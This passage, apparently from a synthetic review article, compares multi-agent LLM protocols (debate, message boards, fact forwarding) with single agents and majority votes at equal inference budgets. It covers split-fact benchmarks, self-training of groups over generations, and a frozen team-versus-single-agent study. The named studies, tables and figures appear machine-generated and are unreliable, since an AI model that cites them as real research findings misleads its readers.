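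Their theory explains why this kind of practice might be needed. It treats an agent's belief as a tally of votes for each answer. Suppose an agent has two votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and then reads five answers, of which half are right on average. The new votes split evenly, so its expected belief in the right answer stays at 0.5. Counting other agents' answers therefore doesn't help on average. If the agent also examines the reasoning, it adds one more vote, with 0.8 of it going to the right answer on average. The right answer then has 2 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 5.3 votes out of 10, and the expected belief rises to 0.53. An equally good critique in the next round adds less than 0.02, because the tally is already larger.

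Later rounds also weaken the final vote. If $N$ agents' answers have correlation $\rho$, they are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters in the theory's bound on the error. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Agents who have read the same discussion tend to give more similar answers, which fits the common finding that debates peak after a round or two.

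SDRL has some advantages over its baseline besides the debate format. It generates 12 or 16 responses for each problem it uses, while the baseline generates eight, so the two don't train on the same number of tokens unless the baseline trains for longer. SDRL also hasn't been shown to replace co-training, since the main comparison is with a model trained to answer alone. The method only fits problems that every agent can see in full. Nothing in the reward encourages a model to write a first answer that is useful to others, so clinic agents trained this way would get better at judging arguments about Harbour but would have no new incentive to mention the closed bridge.

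### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues account for inference tokens with what they call the *equal-budget ladder*. If a group spends 12,000 tokens on a question and an independent agent spends 2,000 on average, the group's budget $n_B$ is equivalent to six independent agents. The group then has to beat three baselines in turn.

| Level | The group is more accurate than |
|---|---|
| 1 | One independent agent |
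| 2 | A majority vote of $n_B$ independent agents |
| 3 | *Pass@n*, the chance that at least one of $n_B$ independent agents is right |

A group that does not clearly beat one agent is at level 0.

Pass@n is a demanding standard. If six agents answer independently and each has a 20% chance of being right on every question, their pass@n is 74% ($1 - 0.8^6$), although a vote among them would often be wrong. No real system can reach pass@n just by sampling answers, because it would have to pick a right answer whenever there is one. No voting rule, judge or other method of picking from independent answers can exceed pass@n, because they all fail when every answer is wrong. A group that exceeds pass@n must therefore have produced some of its right answers through interaction.

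Each independent agent gets only one group member's information. When the facts are split, most agents working alone choose the decoy, so pass@n starts low. Reaching level 3 then shows that the group pooled its facts, but not that it reasons better than one agent with all of them.

### Split facts and shared facts

On HiddenBench, where the facts are split, He and colleagues ran groups of four untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen agents with several protocols.

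| Protocol | Accuracy | Budget (agents) | Pass@n | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 0.369 | 8.6 | 0.700 | 2 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.688 | 8.8 | 0.703 | 2 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that facts differ | 0.841 | 11.1 | 0.732 | 3 |
| Members' facts attached to a shared record | 0.881 | 7.9 | 0.691 | 3 |
| Members forward only their facts | 0.959 | 6.2 | 0.649 | 3 |

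The message board reaches level 2 with an accuracy of only 0.369 because a vote among badly informed agents is easy to beat. Debate does worse than forwarding facts because agents send conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and other agents adopt them. Attaching comments to the facts also lowered accuracy, since a bad argument could mislead even an agent that had read all the facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 0.942, about the same as the best protocol in the table.

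Coordination can also use more tokens than the gain in accuracy justifies. In another test, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to a teammate. Many groups appointed one member to read everything, and accuracy rose from 0.496 to 0.677. But these groups used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, largely on waiting and negotiating, and their accuracy stayed below pass@n. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, groups that followed a prompt written by the model itself, with the roles already settled, scored 0.879 and used as many tokens as 9.2 independent agents. Such a prompt is therefore worth trying before training.

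The results reverse when every agent can see the whole question. He et al. tested debate and two newer methods with 9-billion-parameter agents on six benchmarks, and none beat a majority vote with the same budget. Another system did beat the vote on all four benchmarks where the researchers tried it, but it used a larger, 27-billion-parameter model to choose among the agents' answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 27-billion-parameter groups scored 0.909 with a message board and 0.899 with debate. Neither was clearly better than one agent, and pass@n was about 0.95.

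Some tasks fall between these cases because every agent may open every document but none has time to read them all. On DocSweep, a test of this kind, groups that organized themselves scored 0.200, while groups with assigned reading scored 0.930, which is 0.759 above pass@n. Much of that gap over pass@n arises because each agent is limited to 12 actions, and adding more independent agents doesn't get around this limit. One agent with a longer limit might do far better, so the result shows the value of dividing the reading when each agent has only 12 actions.

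### Training on the group's own messages

He and colleagues also trained groups over several generations. On SplitBench, their own collection of hidden profiles, a program keeps an agent's opening message if it states all of that agent's private facts and takes no position. The model then learns to imitate the messages that passed. To make the second generation, the program samples four openings per agent and keeps the shortest one that passes, which also teaches the agents to use fewer tokens.

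The table shows accuracy minus the untrained agents' pass@n on 196 new tasks. The control repeats the second round of training with messages from the untrained model.

| Model and format | Untrained | First generation | Second generation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, short debate | −0.253 | −0.028 | +0.159 | −0.033 |
| 27 billion parameters, short debate | −0.009 | +0.201 | +0.284 | +0.016 |
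| 4 billion parameters, standard debate | −0.498 | −0.077 | +0.117 | – |

With four more training seeds, the 9-billion-parameter model's lead over the control was 0.115 instead of 0.192, but it was positive in all eight comparisons. At 27 billion parameters, the second step came from a smaller budget, while accuracy stayed the same.

The improvement seems to come from better sharing of facts rather than better reasoning. In the standard debate, a 9-billion-parameter agent given every fact scored 0.927 before training and 0.926 after one generation. On tasks that the agent could solve with every fact both before and after training, the group's accuracy with split facts rose by 17.7 percentage points.

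These results seem to conflict with MAPoRL's failed attempt at imitation. One likely reason is that the two studies filtered their data differently. MAPoRL kept entire discussions that ended well, including any useless or misleading messages in them, while He et al. kept individual messages that did the one thing a hidden profile requires. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation is untested.

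The most direct comparison with individual training used 200 generated tasks in HiddenBench's format. Groups of 9-billion-parameter agents improved from 0.509 to 0.886 over five generations. A separate run reached 0.836 in three generations. He and colleagues compared this run with *single-agent self-training*, in which agents learned from their own solo answers under the same limits on tasks and training tokens. The group scored much higher in every generation.

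This comparison gives the group-trained agents an advantage. He and colleagues tested the individually trained agents without letting them talk, either one at a time or as four independent agents. They were bound to do badly on tasks that no agent can reliably solve without the others' facts, however they had been trained. Letting them debate in the same way as the group-trained agents would show how much the training itself mattered. He and colleagues also used the 200 tasks to help choose which generations to keep, so the group-trained agents' scores are somewhat too high.

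This also doesn't test a team reward, because most of the training imitates messages or answers that passed a check, and no algorithm distributes a group score among the agents. In the HiddenBench runs, the check was agreement with the answer that at least three of four untrained agents gave when they had all the facts. The results therefore support training on messages from group work, but they don't show that group-level rewards beat individual ones. The contradiction audit is a closer test of that claim, because He and colleagues did train on a group score there.

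When all agents have the same information, the benefit of group-reward training is less specific to groups. In PlanBench, a set of planning problems, four agents draft and review plans, and a simulator checks which ones work. Group accuracy rose from 0.613 to 0.950 over four generations, but a single agent's first draft also improved, from 0.371 to 0.672. Part of the gain may come from shorter thinking, since the share of responses cut off by the length limit fell from 60% to 27%. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, six generations raised the average score from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. A control run that kept learning from one fixed generation's games stopped near 2.9.

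### A team and a single agent with the same number of calls

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, found no clear benefit from using a team of agents instead of one. They froze one 7-billion-parameter model and improved only its prompts, having the model rewrite them and keeping versions that scored better. The single agent had one prompt. The team had three, for a planner that sets subgoals, an executor that acts and a critic that steps in when progress stalls. Both setups could make the same total number of model calls while searching for better prompts.

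| Result | Single agent, original prompt | Single agent, improved prompt | Team, improved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks: success | 0.657 | 0.754 | 0.769 |
| WebShop, 80 shopping tasks: score | 0.242 | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| ALFWorld: calls per task at test time | – | 18.0 | 32.2 |

Both sides had the same budget for the prompt search, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls at test time. Its lead of 0.015 on ALFWorld is a difference of two tasks. When Dylan and colleagues gave the team two to three times as much computation for the search, both sides scored 0.739. The search left the planner and critic with empty prompts, and neither had much influence on what the executor did.

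The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the team and the single agent perform equally well. The team succeeded on nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed seven on which the single agent succeeded. These counts give a rough 95% interval for the team's effect, from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 7. The comparison is also narrow in scope, since all three roles used the same small, frozen model and worked on the same task, so no agent held private facts that the others needed. The result is grounds for caution about adding roles to a frozen model without a reason to expect a benefit. It doesn't contradict the gains that MAPoRL and SDRL got from training, or the gains from sharing facts that are split between agents.

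### The comparisons side by side

Two of the comparisons below, between CoSIR and Outcome-RL and between the rewards in the contradiction audit, come from earlier experiments. They are among the few that keep the model and task the same and change mainly the reward.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Also differed | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPoRL or an untrained group | Starting model, number of agents, rounds, test questions | Training | MAPoRL |
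| MAGRPO or one untrained model, summaries | Task and score | Training, number of agents | MAGRPO |
| *Stronger-MAS* or single-agent reinforcement learning, planning | Tasks | Number of agents, workflow | Group |
| SDRL or training to answer alone (Liu and colleagues) | Starting model, source of problems, training algorithm, debate at test time | Debate practice, responses per training problem | SDRL, with individual rewards |
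| Team reward or own success, contradiction audit (He and colleagues) | Starting model, task, training steps, size of the tested group | Reward | Team reward on F1, but Shapley credit beat both |
| CoSIR or Outcome-RL | Starting model, self-play, example requests | What the reward measures and how often it arrives | CoSIR |
| Group or single-agent self-training, hidden profiles (He and colleagues) | Starting model, limits on tasks and training tokens | Source of training messages, conversation at test time | Group |
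| Forwarding facts or pass@n, split facts (He and colleagues) | Model, inference tokens, starting facts per agent | Conversation | Group |
| Debate or majority vote, shared facts (He and colleagues) | Model, inference tokens, information | Conversation | Vote, or no clear difference |
| Team or single agent, improved prompts (Dylan and colleagues) | Frozen model, calls during the search for prompts | Number of roles, calls at test time | No clear difference |
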